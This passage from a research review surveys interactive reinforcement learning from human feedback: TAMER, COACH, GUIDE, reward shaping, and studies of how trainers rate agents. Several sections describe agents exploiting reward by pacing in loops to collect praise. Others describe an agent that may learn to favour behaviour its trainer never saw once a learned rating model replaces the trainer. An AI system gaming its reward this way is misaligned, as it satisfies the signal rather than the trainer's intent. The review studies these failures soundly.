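| Action biasing | Highest Q + βĤ | Task reward |
| Control sharing | Highest Ĥ with probability β, otherwise highest Q | Task reward |
| Q augmentation | Highest Q + βĤ | Task reward, with Q + βĤ replacing Q in the update |

In the corridor, action biasing sends the robot right from the first run, because every Q is still 0 and Ĥ is higher for going right. In all the methods except Q augmentation, β shrinks after each run, so the task reward gradually comes to determine the robot's choices. The robot can then still find a shorter route if the trainer preferred a needlessly long one.

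Knox and Stone tested the methods on the hill-climbing car and on a cart that must balance a pole. Action biasing and control sharing beat both the trainer's model alone and task reward alone, in total reward and in final performance. Reward shaping made no significant difference on the pole task, even with the best β they tried. Knox and Stone concluded that human feedback should guide the choice of actions rather than change the value estimates. The comparison covers many runs but only three trainer models, one of them trained by an author.

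A fixed schedule for β doesn't suit a trainer who gives feedback only some of the time. Knox and Stone therefore made β rise in situations similar to those the trainer had recently judged, and fall when training stopped. Both action biasing and control sharing appeared to perform better than learning from task reward alone, but there were only three runs per condition. Each run needed a new session of about 8 or 15 minutes with a live trainer, whereas a recorded model of a trainer can be reused in any number of experiments.

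Adding feedback to the reward remains popular because it works with any reinforcement learning algorithm. GUIDE adds ratings, and Mathewson and Pilarski added button presses. But the sum may favour a different policy from the one the original reward favours, as with the robot that paced up and down the corridor for ever.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and the agent receives an extra reward

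F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from s to s′. This never changes which policies are best. Any other addition may do so, unless the designer knows more about the task. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is also safe.

If the potential in the corridor is minus the distance to the charger, squares 1 to 5 have potentials of −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the step from square 3 to square 4 earns 0.99 × (−1) + 2 = 1.01, and the step back earns −0.98. Over a whole run, all the potentials cancel except the first and last, so the extra reward from square 1 adds up to 4 whether the robot walks straight to the charger or paces forever. Only the task reward differs, and it is higher for walking to the charger. With the earlier trainer's rewards of +1 and −0.5, walking was worth 3.9 and pacing 25.

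A trainer's presses will rarely fit this formula, but a designer could ask the trainer how promising each state looks and use the answers as potentials. Wiewiora (2003) proved that this has the same effect on learning as adding the potentials to the agent's initial value estimates. The trainer's opinion is therefore a first guess that experience can correct. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, however, most successful systems in robotics have added rewards without this guarantee.

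### Replacing the trainer with a learned model

If the task reward is absent or rare, a model of the trainer can continue to supply feedback after the trainer leaves. A TAMER agent already has such a model, but both the model and the policy stop changing at that point. In GUIDE, a neural network learns to predict the trainer's ratings while the trainer is rating the agent. After ten minutes the network replaces the trainer, and the agent continues to improve its policy using the predicted ratings.

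The main risk is that the agent will start to do things the trainer never saw. For example, the robot might first enter a side passage off the corridor after the trainer has gone. The network will still predict a rating, based on the familiar situation that looks most similar. If that rating is too high, the robot will learn to go there more often, with nobody present to express disapproval. Zhang and colleagues held back one in five recorded runs to check the network's predictions, but those runs came from the same session, so the check gives little information about what the agent might do later. Zhang and colleagues also call it an open question how the network interprets the agent's behaviour.

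Even familiar behaviour may receive inconsistent ratings. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, reanalysed GUIDE's data from 50 trainers. In examples from one trainer, nearly identical stretches of play at least 100 steps apart had received very different ratings. Ji and Chen suggest that trainers reward exploration at first and expect more later. Suppose a trainer rates wandering 0.2 and heading for the treasure 0.6, but later lowers these ratings to −0.3 and 0.1. If the agent mostly wandered early on and mostly headed for the treasure later, the network will learn mainly from ratings of 0.2 for wandering and 0.1 for heading for the treasure. It will then favour wandering, even though the trainer always rated wandering lower.

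Pref-GUIDE compares only ratings given close together. Each group of ten consecutive ratings covers five seconds and yields 45 pairs. The stretch with the higher rating counts as preferred, unless the difference is below 5% of the scale, in which case the pair counts as a tie. A network then learns a score r for each stretch of behaviour, so that

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

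These scores become the reward for further training. With data from the 15 trainers who did best on cognitive tests, this method beat GUIDE's network in all three games, but with data from all 50 trainers, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in one of the maze games. Comparing nearby ratings can correct for slowly changing standards, but not for careless ratings.

Ji and Chen's second version trains one network per person and has all 50 vote on every pair. It then trains a new network, using the share of votes as the label rather than the bare majority. This version gave the best results in all three games, and in the two maze games it beat a detailed reward written by experts. But it uses more than eight hours of feedback for each maze game, and averaging 50 people makes little sense where tastes differ, as with salad dressing. Each network also votes mostly on behaviour from other people's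 sessions, which its own trainer never saw. Voting can cancel the errors of individual networks, but not errors that most of them share.

### Choosing when to ask

While the trainer is still there, the agent can use *active querying*, which means asking about behaviour for which its model's predictions are uncertain. In the corridor, suppose Advise gives a probability of 0.94 that going right is correct on square 2 and 0.5 on square 4, and the trainer is right 80% of the time. The robot should ask about square 4, because the answer would determine which way it goes there, whereas it would go right on square 2 whatever the trainer answered. With neural networks, a common approach is to train several and ask about the cases where their predictions differ most.

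Credit assignment is easier when the agent asks a question, because the question establishes what the answer refers to. Christiano and colleagues' system, for example, chose which video clips people should compare. But most systems wait for the trainer to offer feedback. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) classifies 22 selected examples, and the agent takes the initiative in only six. Questions take up the trainer's time, and an agent that has to act immediately may not be able to wait for the answer. Disagreement between networks' predictions is also an imperfect guide to what the agent should ask, because networks trained on the same feedback can agree on a wrong prediction.

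## Experiments in which people train agents by hand

The methods described so far rest on assumptions about how people react, when they give no feedback, and how their standards change, so they need to be tested with real trainers. In most of the experiments below, a trainer taught an agent for two to thirty minutes. The meaning of the results depends largely on what each agent was compared with. Some researchers compared their agent with an older method that also used human feedback, and others with an agent that learned from the task reward alone. Only one group also compared its agents with agents trained on a detailed reward written by experts.

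### A fast start and a low ceiling

Tetris suits human trainers because anyone can see that a badly placed piece has left a hole in the stack. For the first TAMER experiment, Knox and Stone recruited nine people, gave them brief instructions and told them nothing about how the agent learned. Five knew artificial intelligence well, and four had no background in computer science. The agent chose where to place each piece from a list of legal positions. It represented the board with 22 numbers, including the heights of the ten columns, the differences between neighbouring columns and the number of holes.

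By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. Knox and Stone compared this with other researchers' published results for programs that learned without a trainer.

| Agent | Lines cleared in game 3 | Lines cleared at its peak | Games needed to reach the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 66 | 66 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | About 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
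| Cross-entropy method with reinforcement learning | About 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | About 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

The human trainers gave the agent a large head start. The only program that came close was a rejected version of the relational learner, which cleared about 42 lines in its third game but had lost that skill by the fifth. In the long run, however, three of the four programs far surpassed TAMER, and the genetic algorithm cleared almost 9,000 times as many lines.

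Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought they could not teach the agent to play any better. Knox and Stone suspect that the learning rule limited the agent, since some of the stronger programs used the same description of the board. A later, improved algorithm supports this. *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping* gives its final performance as "anecdotally five to ten times as high", which would be roughly 330 to 660 lines, still far below the best programs.

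The pattern seen in Tetris also appeared in Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car must climb a hill. TAMER agents found a good policy after very few attempts, but well-tuned agents that learned from the task reward did better after many more attempts.

### From 22 numbers to camera images

The Tetris agent relied on 22 numbers chosen by an expert, while Deep TAMER had to learn Atari Bowling from the 51,200 pixels in the two most recent screen images. Warnell and colleagues had nine people play two games each, to record their own scores, and then practise training for ten minutes. Each then trained a new agent for 15 minutes under an experimenter's supervision. Five trainers followed the same procedure with the original TAMER.

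The original TAMER learned nothing useful from the images, probably because its prediction is a weighted sum, which is too simple for raw pixels. The Deep TAMER agents passed the trainers' average score after about seven minutes, and by the end had also passed a professional game tester's average. Six of the nine agents finished with higher scores than their own trainers, and the other three roughly matched theirs. Two ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms, Double DQN and A3C, made no useful progress in the same 15 minutes.

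COACH was tried on a physical robot with a camera. MacGlashan and colleagues used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds. The trainer, one of the co-authors, gave feedback of +1, +4 or −1 with a game controller, and taught the robot five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder:

- follow the ball
- approach the ball when it is far away and back off when it is near
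- back off when the ball is near and turn away when it is far
- go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder
- go to the cylinder

The robot learned each behaviour in less than two minutes, including the time the trainer spent checking the behaviour. With TAMER, it learned only the first three. The trainer had taught the other two in stages, and with TAMER the robot tended to forget earlier lessons while learning later ones. For example, after learning to approach the cylinder, it forgot part of what it had learned about the ball and drifted off course.

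For the last behaviour, the trainer used a technique from animal training. The robot first learned to follow the ball, and the trainer then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and pressed +4. COACH credits each press to earlier steps as well as the latest one, with less credit for older steps. For an ordinary press, the credit halved about every half second, but for +4 it halved only about every four minutes. A step taken two minutes before a +4 press still received about 70% as much credit as the latest one, so a single press could reinforce the whole walk. TAMER divided each press among steps taken 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier, and MacGlashan and colleagues expected it to fail here. This part of the comparison therefore tests the long-lasting +4 as much as it tests whether feedback estimates the advantage.

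The trainer, a co-author, knew which training strategies COACH was designed to support and used them on purpose. The demonstration shows that a robot can learn quickly from a camera and a few buttons, but someone unfamiliar with COACH might have needed much longer or failed.

Another way to help an agent learn from images is to collect more information with each judgment. A label of "bad" doesn't identify what the agent overlooked. *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2021) introduced EXPAND, a method in which the agent shows the trainer a recent stretch of play. The trainer labels actions "good" or "bad" and draws boxes around the objects that matter. If a self-driving car should have braked, for example, the trainer would mark the stop sign. Software follows the marked objects from image to image, so the trainer doesn't have to redraw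 every box. The program then makes several copies of each image, blurs everything except the marked objects, and trains the agent's network to give the same value estimates for the copies as for the original. One judgment provides several training examples, and the agent learns to ignore the background.

Guan and colleagues tested EXPAND on a simple taxi game and four Atari games, and reported that it needed over 30% fewer human signals. Their trial with people had three runs of at most 30 minutes each, too few to establish a reduction of that size for human trainers. Fewer signals also don't necessarily mean less work, because marking objects takes longer than pressing a button.

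### Fifty novices and three games

The experiment with GUIDE was much larger. Zhang and colleagues recruited 50 adults who knew nothing about the algorithm or the tasks, paid them $20 per session and asked them only to assess how well the agents were doing. Each agent trained for ten minutes on ratings that its trainer gave continuously with a mouse, then for ten more on ratings from a network that had learned to imitate that trainer.

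There were three games. In Find Treasure, the agent has at most 15 seconds to find a treasure in a maze and sees only the parts it has already explored. It picks the next place to go, and a separate program steers it there. It loses a point for every step and gains ten for reaching the treasure. Hide-and-Seek works the same way, except that the agent must catch an opponent that moves away when the agent comes near. The third game is a modified version of Bowling, in which the agent receives a point for each pin it knocks down.

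Zhang and colleagues compared several agents, which learned from different combinations of human feedback and programmed reward.

| Agent | Feedback from people | Reward from the program |
|---|---|---|
| GUIDE | Continuous ratings | Points from the game |
| Updated Deep TAMER | "Good", "neutral" or "bad" | None |
| Unaided agents (DDPG and SAC) | None | Points from the game |
| Agent with an expert-designed reward (two maze games only) | None | Points from the game, plus rewards for exploring and for getting closer to a visible target |

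In the two maze games, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30 percentage points higher than that of DDPG, the algorithm it is built on, and up to 50 points higher than Deep TAMER's. GUIDE also reached the unaided agents' level in half the training time. These figures seem to describe the 15 trainers who did best on a set of cognitive tests. With all 50 trainers included, GUIDE's lead over Deep TAMER was up to 40 points, and it also beat the unaided agent by what Zhang and colleagues call a large margin.

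The comparison with DDPG is more informative than the one with Deep TAMER, because GUIDE uses the same algorithm and game points as DDPG and adds only the human feedback and the network that imitates it. Deep TAMER used a different kind of feedback from GUIDE and had no game points, so the 50-point gap cannot show that continuous ratings are better than a choice of three.

On Bowling, all the methods did about equally well, with a slight advantage for GUIDE. This is surprising after Deep TAMER's success with Bowling, but the game had been modified. In the original version, Warnell and colleagues' agent chose an action about 20 times per second and had to wait for the ball to reach the pins. In the modified version, a single action sets the ball's starting position, the point where it begins to curve and the direction of the curve, and the agent immediately receives the score for that roll.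 An agent can learn from such immediate rewards on its own, so a human trainer has little to add. The trainer probably helped in the original game because the agent had to wait so long for a reward.

A similar explanation fits the mazes, where the points give the agent no information about the treasure until it happens to find it. Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the maze the agents uncovered. After two minutes of feedback from the 15 best-scoring trainers, guided agents already explored faster than five runs of the unaided agent. The unaided agents caught up later in training, so at least part of the benefit was that guided agents learned to search sooner.

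It is harder to judge how much the imitating network helped. The predictions that Zhang and colleagues show for new runs look sensible, but they don't show how the agents would have done in the second ten minutes with the game points alone.

### Differences between trainers

Before training their agents, participants in the GUIDE experiment took six short cognitive tests. They lined up a ball with a target by eye, clicked when the screen changed colour, and predicted where a moving ball would go. They also rotated shapes in their heads, picked the piece that fitted another, and identified a maze from a video of someone moving through it.

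Trainers who ranked higher on these tests tended to produce better agents. Zhang and colleagues report this link as statistically significant (p = 0.001), but the strength of the link is unknown because they print the correlation coefficient as 7.522, and a correlation coefficient cannot be greater than 1. The two tests that involved rotating and fitting shapes were the best predictors overall. In Hide-and-Seek, trainers with faster reactions also did better. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these trainers' ratings matched the agent's actions more closely, which is plausible because the program shifted everyone's ratings back by the same one second.

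The correlation could come from effort rather than ability, because a person who concentrates on a dull test is likely to concentrate on a dull training session too. Six tests and three games also give 18 possible pairs, so about one would appear significant at the usual 5% level by chance.

Ji and Chen's later analysis of the same recordings suggests that the low scorers' feedback was still useful. Networks trained on each of the 50 people voted on which of two stretches of behaviour was better. In each game, the networks of the 15 lowest scorers, 30% of the group, cast 29% to 30% of the winning votes. If those networks had been much less reliable than the others, their share would have been lower. Agents trained on the votes also did about equally well whether they continued from sessions with the top 15 trainers or with all 50. A household robot with one owner couldn't pool votes this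 way.

### Rating recordings

People who watch recordings of an agent can pause, replay or skip a clip, while a live trainer has to keep up with the agent. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) asked eight people to rate short clips of simulated robots. Seven rated clips of Reacher, an arm that must move its tip to a target and hold it there, and six rated clips of Hopper, a one-legged robot that must hop forward without falling. All but one had expertise in computing, and three worked on reinforcement learning. The whole session took about an hour.

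The participants chose their own number of grades. Kharyal and colleagues randomly drew 100 ratings per person and task, used them to train five reward models, and used each model to train a separate agent. Repeating the training five times shows how much the results vary by chance but does not increase the number of participants.

Their method, R4, takes one clip from each grade. The reward model predicts the total reward for every clip, the program ranks the clips by these totals, and training reduces the average squared difference between rank and grade. Suppose a participant has graded three clips 1, 2 and 0, and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The error is then

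(1² + 0² + 1²) / 3 ≈ 0.67.

If the model ranked all three in the participant's order, the error would be 0. R4 therefore requires only that clips with higher grades receive higher totals. The older method used for comparison pushes all clips with the same grade towards the same total, even if some are better than others.

R4 did better than the older method on both tasks. Its agents averaged −27.7 on Reacher, where scores closer to zero are better, and 1,410 on Hopper, compared with −44.6 and 724 for the older method. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.006), despite the small number of participants.

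Participants used between 4 and 12 grades to rate the clips, and some gave a particular grade to only one clip. They also often gave different ratings to clips with similar task scores. Kharyal and colleagues see this as evidence that people express preferences that the task score misses. Some of the differences may be preferences, especially as the instructions for Reacher recommended slow, controlled movements, but others may be inconsistency, and the study cannot separate the two. Kharyal and colleagues also judged the finished agents by the task score, so an agent that followed a participant's unusual preferences would have scored lower.

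Participants found the work easy. They rated their workload at an average of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7 on the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire on how demanding a task felt. The first three people took part before Kharyal and colleagues introduced the questionnaire.

The design of the rating tool may also matter. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a trial in which ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning spent 21 minutes with each of two tools. One showed pairs of behaviours, and the other let them explore and compare whole groups, so that they could express more preferences in the same time. The group tool led to the better policy in seven of the ten sessions. This is encouraging, but if the two tools were equally good, the group tool would still come out ahead in at least seven of ten sessions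 about 17% of the time.

### Stronger rewards, longer tasks and less willing trainers

In the experiments that compared human feedback with task reward, feedback mainly helped agents improve sooner, on tasks with short attempts. It is less clear whether feedback would still help if a programmer wrote a better reward. Zhang and colleagues treated their expert-designed maze reward as an upper bound, and the agents of the best-scoring trainers came close to it, but Ji and Chen's voting method beat it by pooling feedback from 50 people. The experts could also have written many other rewards. A fairer test would give a programmer as many hours to improve the reward as the trainers spent on feedback.

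Researchers need a score to measure how well an agent has learned, so they usually pick games and simulations that already have one. Human feedback should be most valuable for tasks where nobody can write such a score, such as cleaning a table. The TurtleBot behaviours are closer to those tasks, but without a score, MacGlashan and colleagues could only describe whether the robot had learned them.

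Short attempts also make the trainer's job easier. A Find Treasure attempt lasts at most 15 seconds, so a trainer sees at least 40 of them in ten minutes, and soon learns which kinds of behaviour lead to the treasure. With a task that takes an hour, the same trainer would not see a single attempt through to the end. Ji and Chen let agents train for 50 minutes after the human phase in the maze games, but this extended the agent's practice and not the task or the trainer's involvement. (For Bowling they give five minutes of human feedback, whereas Zhang and colleagues give ten, although both describe the same recordings.)

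Finally, most of these trainers had a reason to make an effort, as they included a co-author, people under an experimenter's supervision, paid participants and specialists in the field. Even in a favourable setting, some people give no feedback. Coroiu and colleagues recruited 48 people from within two German research sites for a virtual-reality experiment in which some could give feedback whenever they wanted and others received prompts. Four gave none, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. This makes sense in a study of how people give feedback, but it hides a problem that a real product would face, because an agent that relied on any of those four for its training would have learned nothing.

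## Experiments on how people give feedback

An agent may learn badly because the algorithm is weak or because the trainer's signals don't mean what the algorithm assumes. To find out what people mean by their signals, several groups of researchers asked people to teach an agent a small task and recorded every signal. In some experiments they also scripted the agent, so that all trainers reacted to the same behaviour.

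### Sophie's Kitchen

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a virtual robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen had about 10,000 states, and some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, ended the attempt. Sophie learned by Q-learning and added up the trainer's signals as reward.

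Trainers dragged the mouse up for a positive message or down for a negative one, on a scale from −1 to 1. They could click on an object first to show that the message was about it. They could not tell Sophie what to do. They earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the cake Sophie could bake alone at the end, and all but one of them succeeded.

The clicks on objects did not affect Sophie's learning. Thomaz and colleagues included them only to see what people were trying to communicate. Feedback should concern the object that Sophie has just used, but eight of the 18 trainers used fewer than half of their object messages this way. Fifteen trainers also sent rewards to the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf. Sophie had not yet done anything useful with it, so these trainers were apparently suggesting what to pick up next, as many confirmed in interviews.

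Q-learning, TAMER and Advise treat feedback as referring to past actions. If Sophie has just put the eggs back on the shelf and the trainer praises the bowl to get her to use it next, Q-learning makes her more likely to put the eggs back again. The interface may have encouraged such messages, since it let people point at objects but gave them no way to make a request. But most people tried to use the messages as guidance even though the instructions described them as feedback.

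The next version of the game had a separate channel for guidance. Right-clicking an object drew Sophie's attention to it, and Sophie then tried to choose an action involving it. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal's second paper with that main title, reports that a new group of trainers produced significant improvements on several measures of learning. This supports treating guidance and feedback as different inputs. Part of the gain probably came from the extra information, because a click on the bowl rules out most of the two to seven actions that Sophie could otherwise try.

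Trainers in the first study also gave more praise than criticism. On average, 69.8% of their messages were positive, and praise was already more common in the first quarter of the session. Thomaz and colleagues offer two explanations. People may have wanted to encourage Sophie, and several said they believed praise worked better. Or they may have given up on criticism because Sophie showed no immediate reaction to it. To test the second explanation, they planned a version in which Sophie would respond to criticism by undoing the last action where possible. The bias violates the assumption that a trainer's rewards and punishments balance around zero. This matters most for algorithms that add them up.

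### One step, three reactions

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people judge an action by itself or in the light of what the agent usually does. Workers on Mechanical Turk trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without touching the green ones. The dog had one of three routes:

- a "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares
- an "alright" dog avoided them but took a detour
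- a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route

Participants first learned which kind of dog they had and saw examples of its behaviour. They then watched three runs and rated every step on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (treats), with 0 for doing nothing. The ratings did not affect the dog's behaviour. In the first two runs it followed its usual route, and in the third it always took the "alright" route, so the first step of the third run was identical for everyone.

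| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating of the step | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

The ratings after bad behaviour differed by roughly one standard deviation from those in each of the other two groups (p < 0.01). Neither the original paper nor a later account by one of its researchers, in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition* (Wang, 2020), gives the number of participants. The means, standard deviations and test results are consistent with about 15 to 20 people per group, which is enough to detect a difference this large but not to estimate its size precisely.

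The result contradicts the assumption, shared by TAMER, Advise and SABL, that an action gets the same feedback however well the agent is doing. Suppose one trainer reacted like the first group early in training and like the third group later. A TAMER agent that received equal numbers of both ratings would predict an average of −0.5 for the step, almost the same as for a step that got no reaction.

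COACH, which treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage, predicts the difference between the groups but not all of the ratings. If a dog always takes the detour, the first step of the detour is exactly as good as its usual behaviour, so the advantage is 0, but participants rated the step −18.3. They may have compared it with the shortest route and made allowances only for dogs that had been worse. Wang suggests another reason, which is that trainers become disappointed when an agent stops improving and start to criticize behaviour they used to accept.

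To measure how much a wrong assumption harms training, Wang ran three algorithms on a larger version of the dog's grid, with a program as the trainer. Each combination had 99 training runs.

| Simulated feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward at the goal, punishment on forbidden squares | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Learned only when feedback also reached earlier steps |
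| Praise for every correct step | Failed because of loops | Learned well | Learned slightly less well than TAMER |
| The advantage of each step | Still failed in 14% of runs after 100 attempts | Never improved in 29% of runs | Learned best |

COACH's success in the last row is almost guaranteed, because the program calculated its feedback with the formula that COACH is designed for. The failures of Q-learning and TAMER are more informative, because each did well with one kind of feedback and badly with another, and human trainers don't say which kind they are giving.

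### Incentives or messages

A dog given a biscuit may repeat an action to get more biscuits, or it may take the biscuit as a sign that the action was what its owner wanted. Psychologists have traditionally started from the first idea. In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) compare the role of gravity in physics to that of the tendency to repeat what is pleasant and avoid what is unpleasant. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, tested which idea people follow when they teach. They looked for what Knox and Stone call positive circuits, which are loops of behavior that earn the learner a net reward each time it repeats them. Trainers should avoid creating these loops if they think of feedback as an incentive, but have no reason to worry about them if they think of it as a message.

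In the task, a dog on a grid of nine squares had to follow a path up and then right, from the bottom left corner to a house in the top right, without stepping on four garden squares. In the first experiment, 39 people rated all 24 possible moves, each made by a different dog, on a slider from a shock (−1) to treats (1). They also judged whether a dog would prefer certain mixtures of reward and punishment to nothing. For example, 25 of them thought a dog would accept two scoldings to get two words of praise.

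By these standards, 36 of the 39 participants had created at least one loop that they themselves should have expected a dog to enjoy. In one loop, the dog follows the path for three steps and then returns to the start through the garden, trampling the flowers. It still gains 1.2 points per round on average. Knox and Stone had already found loops in models of their trainers' feedback, but this experiment shows that the loops don't come only from how a program converts praise into numbers.

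Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 people to check whether the mixture of words and physical rewards had confused anyone. Half used a scale with only physical consequences, from a shock to a biscuit, and half used one with only words. In the first group, 36 of 40 people created loops, compared with 35 of 40 in the second.

The ratings in the first experiment averaged −0.03, showing no positive bias, unlike the feedback in Sophie's Kitchen. Sophie's trainers chose when to respond, whereas the Mechanical Turk workers saw every good and bad move once and had to rate each one. The bias may therefore lie partly in which actions people react to, rather than in how kindly they judge each one. The workers also met each dog only once, so they had less reason to encourage it.

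People gave feedback in different ways. One group of 15 praised correct moves and punished incorrect ones, as Advise and SABL assume. Another group of 16 praised any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction. In the corridor, this would be like saying "good" whenever the robot moves, even away from the charger. Neither TAMER nor Advise could learn the correct direction from such feedback. Ho and colleagues suggest that these people may have wanted to teach the dog first to stay on the path and then to reach the house, but an experiment with isolated moves cannot test this.

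### Teaching a learner that exploits praise

Trainers might create loops through inattention and remove them as soon as a dog begins to go round in circles. To test this, Ho and colleagues ran three more experiments, each with 180 people, in which the learner responded to the feedback. Four of their six algorithms maximized the sum of the rewards, and the other two treated each signal as evidence of what the trainer wanted. Every participant taught one learner for ten "days" of up to ten steps each.

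With every algorithm, people taught the learner to stay on the path, but learners that maximized reward often walked back and forth there instead of entering the house. People were significantly more successful with learners that interpreted feedback as evidence. Lack of time cannot explain the failures, because simulated trainers who gave a large reward only at the house had taught all six algorithms within the same number of days. In the first of the three experiments, learners that planned ahead did worse than those that relied on trial and error, because planning helped them find these loops.

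Trainers praised the steps along the way about as much when a dog was exploiting that praise as when it was not, and in the first experiment they gave slightly more to the dogs that planned ahead. The results were similar when the dog never made random moves and when the learner was a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

This result does not necessarily conflict with Knox and Stone's maze experiment, in which most trainers of far-sighted robots gave mainly negative feedback, because the two groups measured different things. Ho and colleagues compared the feedback for the same correct steps, while Knox and Stone compared total praise with total criticism. A robot that keeps going wrong will attract more criticism even if its trainer never changes strategy, so the totals alone cannot show whether Knox and Stone's trainers adapted.

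These results favour algorithms that treat feedback as evidence about what the trainer wants over algorithms that add it up as reward, but they do not show that people never use incentives. Ho and colleagues designed the task so that the two ideas would lead to different feedback. For a single action, such as pressing a lever, they lead to the same feedback. The learners also had no desires of their own, unlike a real dog that enjoys digging in flower beds. None of the learners was described as a robot, although the agent's appearance made little difference to the paid workers in Loftin and colleagues' study.

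*Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference* reports four experiments in which people expected harmless punishments with a clear message to work as well as harmful ones, and in some situations preferred the harmless ones. They also expected learning to depend on how easily the learner could work out what the punishment meant. A program that treats a scolding scored −0.5 as half as strong as a shock may therefore misinterpret what the trainer meant.

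### Whether praise rises or falls

Thomaz and colleagues found that the number of messages people sent Sophie per action rose over the first three quarters of the session, and approached or passed one for many trainers. They had expected it to fall as people got used to teaching her. In interviews, people said they had realized at some point that their feedback was helping, even though Sophie did not react at once. MacGlashan and colleagues, by contrast, cite earlier reports that trainers give less feedback over time.

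Ho and colleagues had people train a dog that improved on a fixed schedule, whatever the trainer did. In the longer of two experiments, 41 people trained it for 13 days, and the dog made no mistakes from day 5 to day 11. Average praise for the correct steps along the path fell from about 0.9 to 0.43, still close to the "Good dog!" mark at 0.5. If praise kept falling at the same rate, it would reach zero after about nine more days. In the shorter experiment, with 37 people and only two perfect days, praise on the last day was still 0.65.

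These figures fit neither of the simplest models. If praise only marked an action as correct, it should have stayed the same, and if it measured the advantage, as COACH assumes, it should have disappeared once the dog was perfect. COACH also needs trainers who can tell how well the agent is doing, and the results support this better. People's daily ratings of the dog's ability closely followed its true ability, with average correlations of 0.95 and 0.93 in the two experiments. They were worse at judging how much it had improved since the day before (0.44 and 0.49).

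The results may differ from those of Sophie's Kitchen because the studies were designed differently. Thomaz and colleagues counted positive and negative messages together, so the increase they found is not necessarily an increase in praise. Ho and colleagues required a response to every step, so only the strength of the responses could change. Sophie's trainers also had to discover that a slow, erratic learner was responding to their feedback. They could stop as soon as they thought it had learned the task, while the dog's trainers had to continue through a week of perfect behaviour. People may well respond more often while they are finding out that feedback works, and praise less warmly once the learner has mastered the task.

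Boredom could also weaken praise over a long session. It cannot easily explain the virtual dog experiment, where all three groups had watched two runs before rating the critical step, but it could explain part of the decline over 13 days. A better test would give each trainer one agent throughout, let trainers stay silent, and count praise and criticism separately. Some agents would master the task while others kept making mistakes. A decline in praise for both groups would suggest boredom, while a decline only after mastery would support COACH.

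## How much feedback people give and how long they keep it up

In a single session, a trainer may give an agent fewer than ten signals or more than two thousand. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020) had 20 students help a simulated car up a hill, and recorded advice on an average of 9.15 steps per person. In a virtual-reality experiment at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), Coroiu and colleagues had people judge a robot while the people themselves sorted crates, and received 5 to 9 judgments from each. The people who tested EXPAND for Guan and colleagues only watched and labeled replays, and each produced over 2,000 labels.

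### Counting the signals

| Study | Interface | Session length | Signals per person | Signals per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (GUIDE) | Mouse pointer on a scale, read twice a second | 10 minutes | About 1,200 readings | 120 |
| Guan and colleagues, labels only | "Good" or "bad" during a replay | At most 30 minutes | 2,405 | 80 |
| Guan and colleagues, labels and marked objects (EXPAND) | The same, plus boxes around objects | At most 30 minutes | 2,026 | 68 |
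| Coroiu and colleagues, prompted | Thumbs up or down when asked | At most 15 minutes | 9.22 | 0.6 |
| Coroiu and colleagues, self-initiated | Thumbs up or down at any time | At most 15 minutes | 5.24 | 0.35 |
| Bignold and colleagues | Two keys, half a second per step | Until the trainer stopped | 9.15 | – |

The rates assume that people used the whole session, so they may be too low where a session had only an upper limit.

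The totals also count different things. GUIDE recorded the pointer's position twice a second whether or not the trainer had moved it, so many of the 1,200 readings repeat the previous one. Guan and colleagues applied each signal to all the frames shown between 0.2 and 2 seconds earlier, so 2,405 may be the number of labelled frames rather than key presses. If the replay ran at 15 frames per second, one press would label 27 frames, and 2,405 labels would take about 90 presses, or three a minute.

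Even the highest totals are small compared with a training run of a million steps, which is short for deep reinforcement learning. Over such a run, 2,405 labels would average one every 416 steps, and the 9.22 prompted judgments would average one every 108,000. Guan and colleagues avoided this problem partly by keeping the run short. They asked for labels after every ten attempts of at most 1,000 steps each and allowed about five minutes each time, so half an hour of labelling corresponds to up to roughly 60,000 steps.

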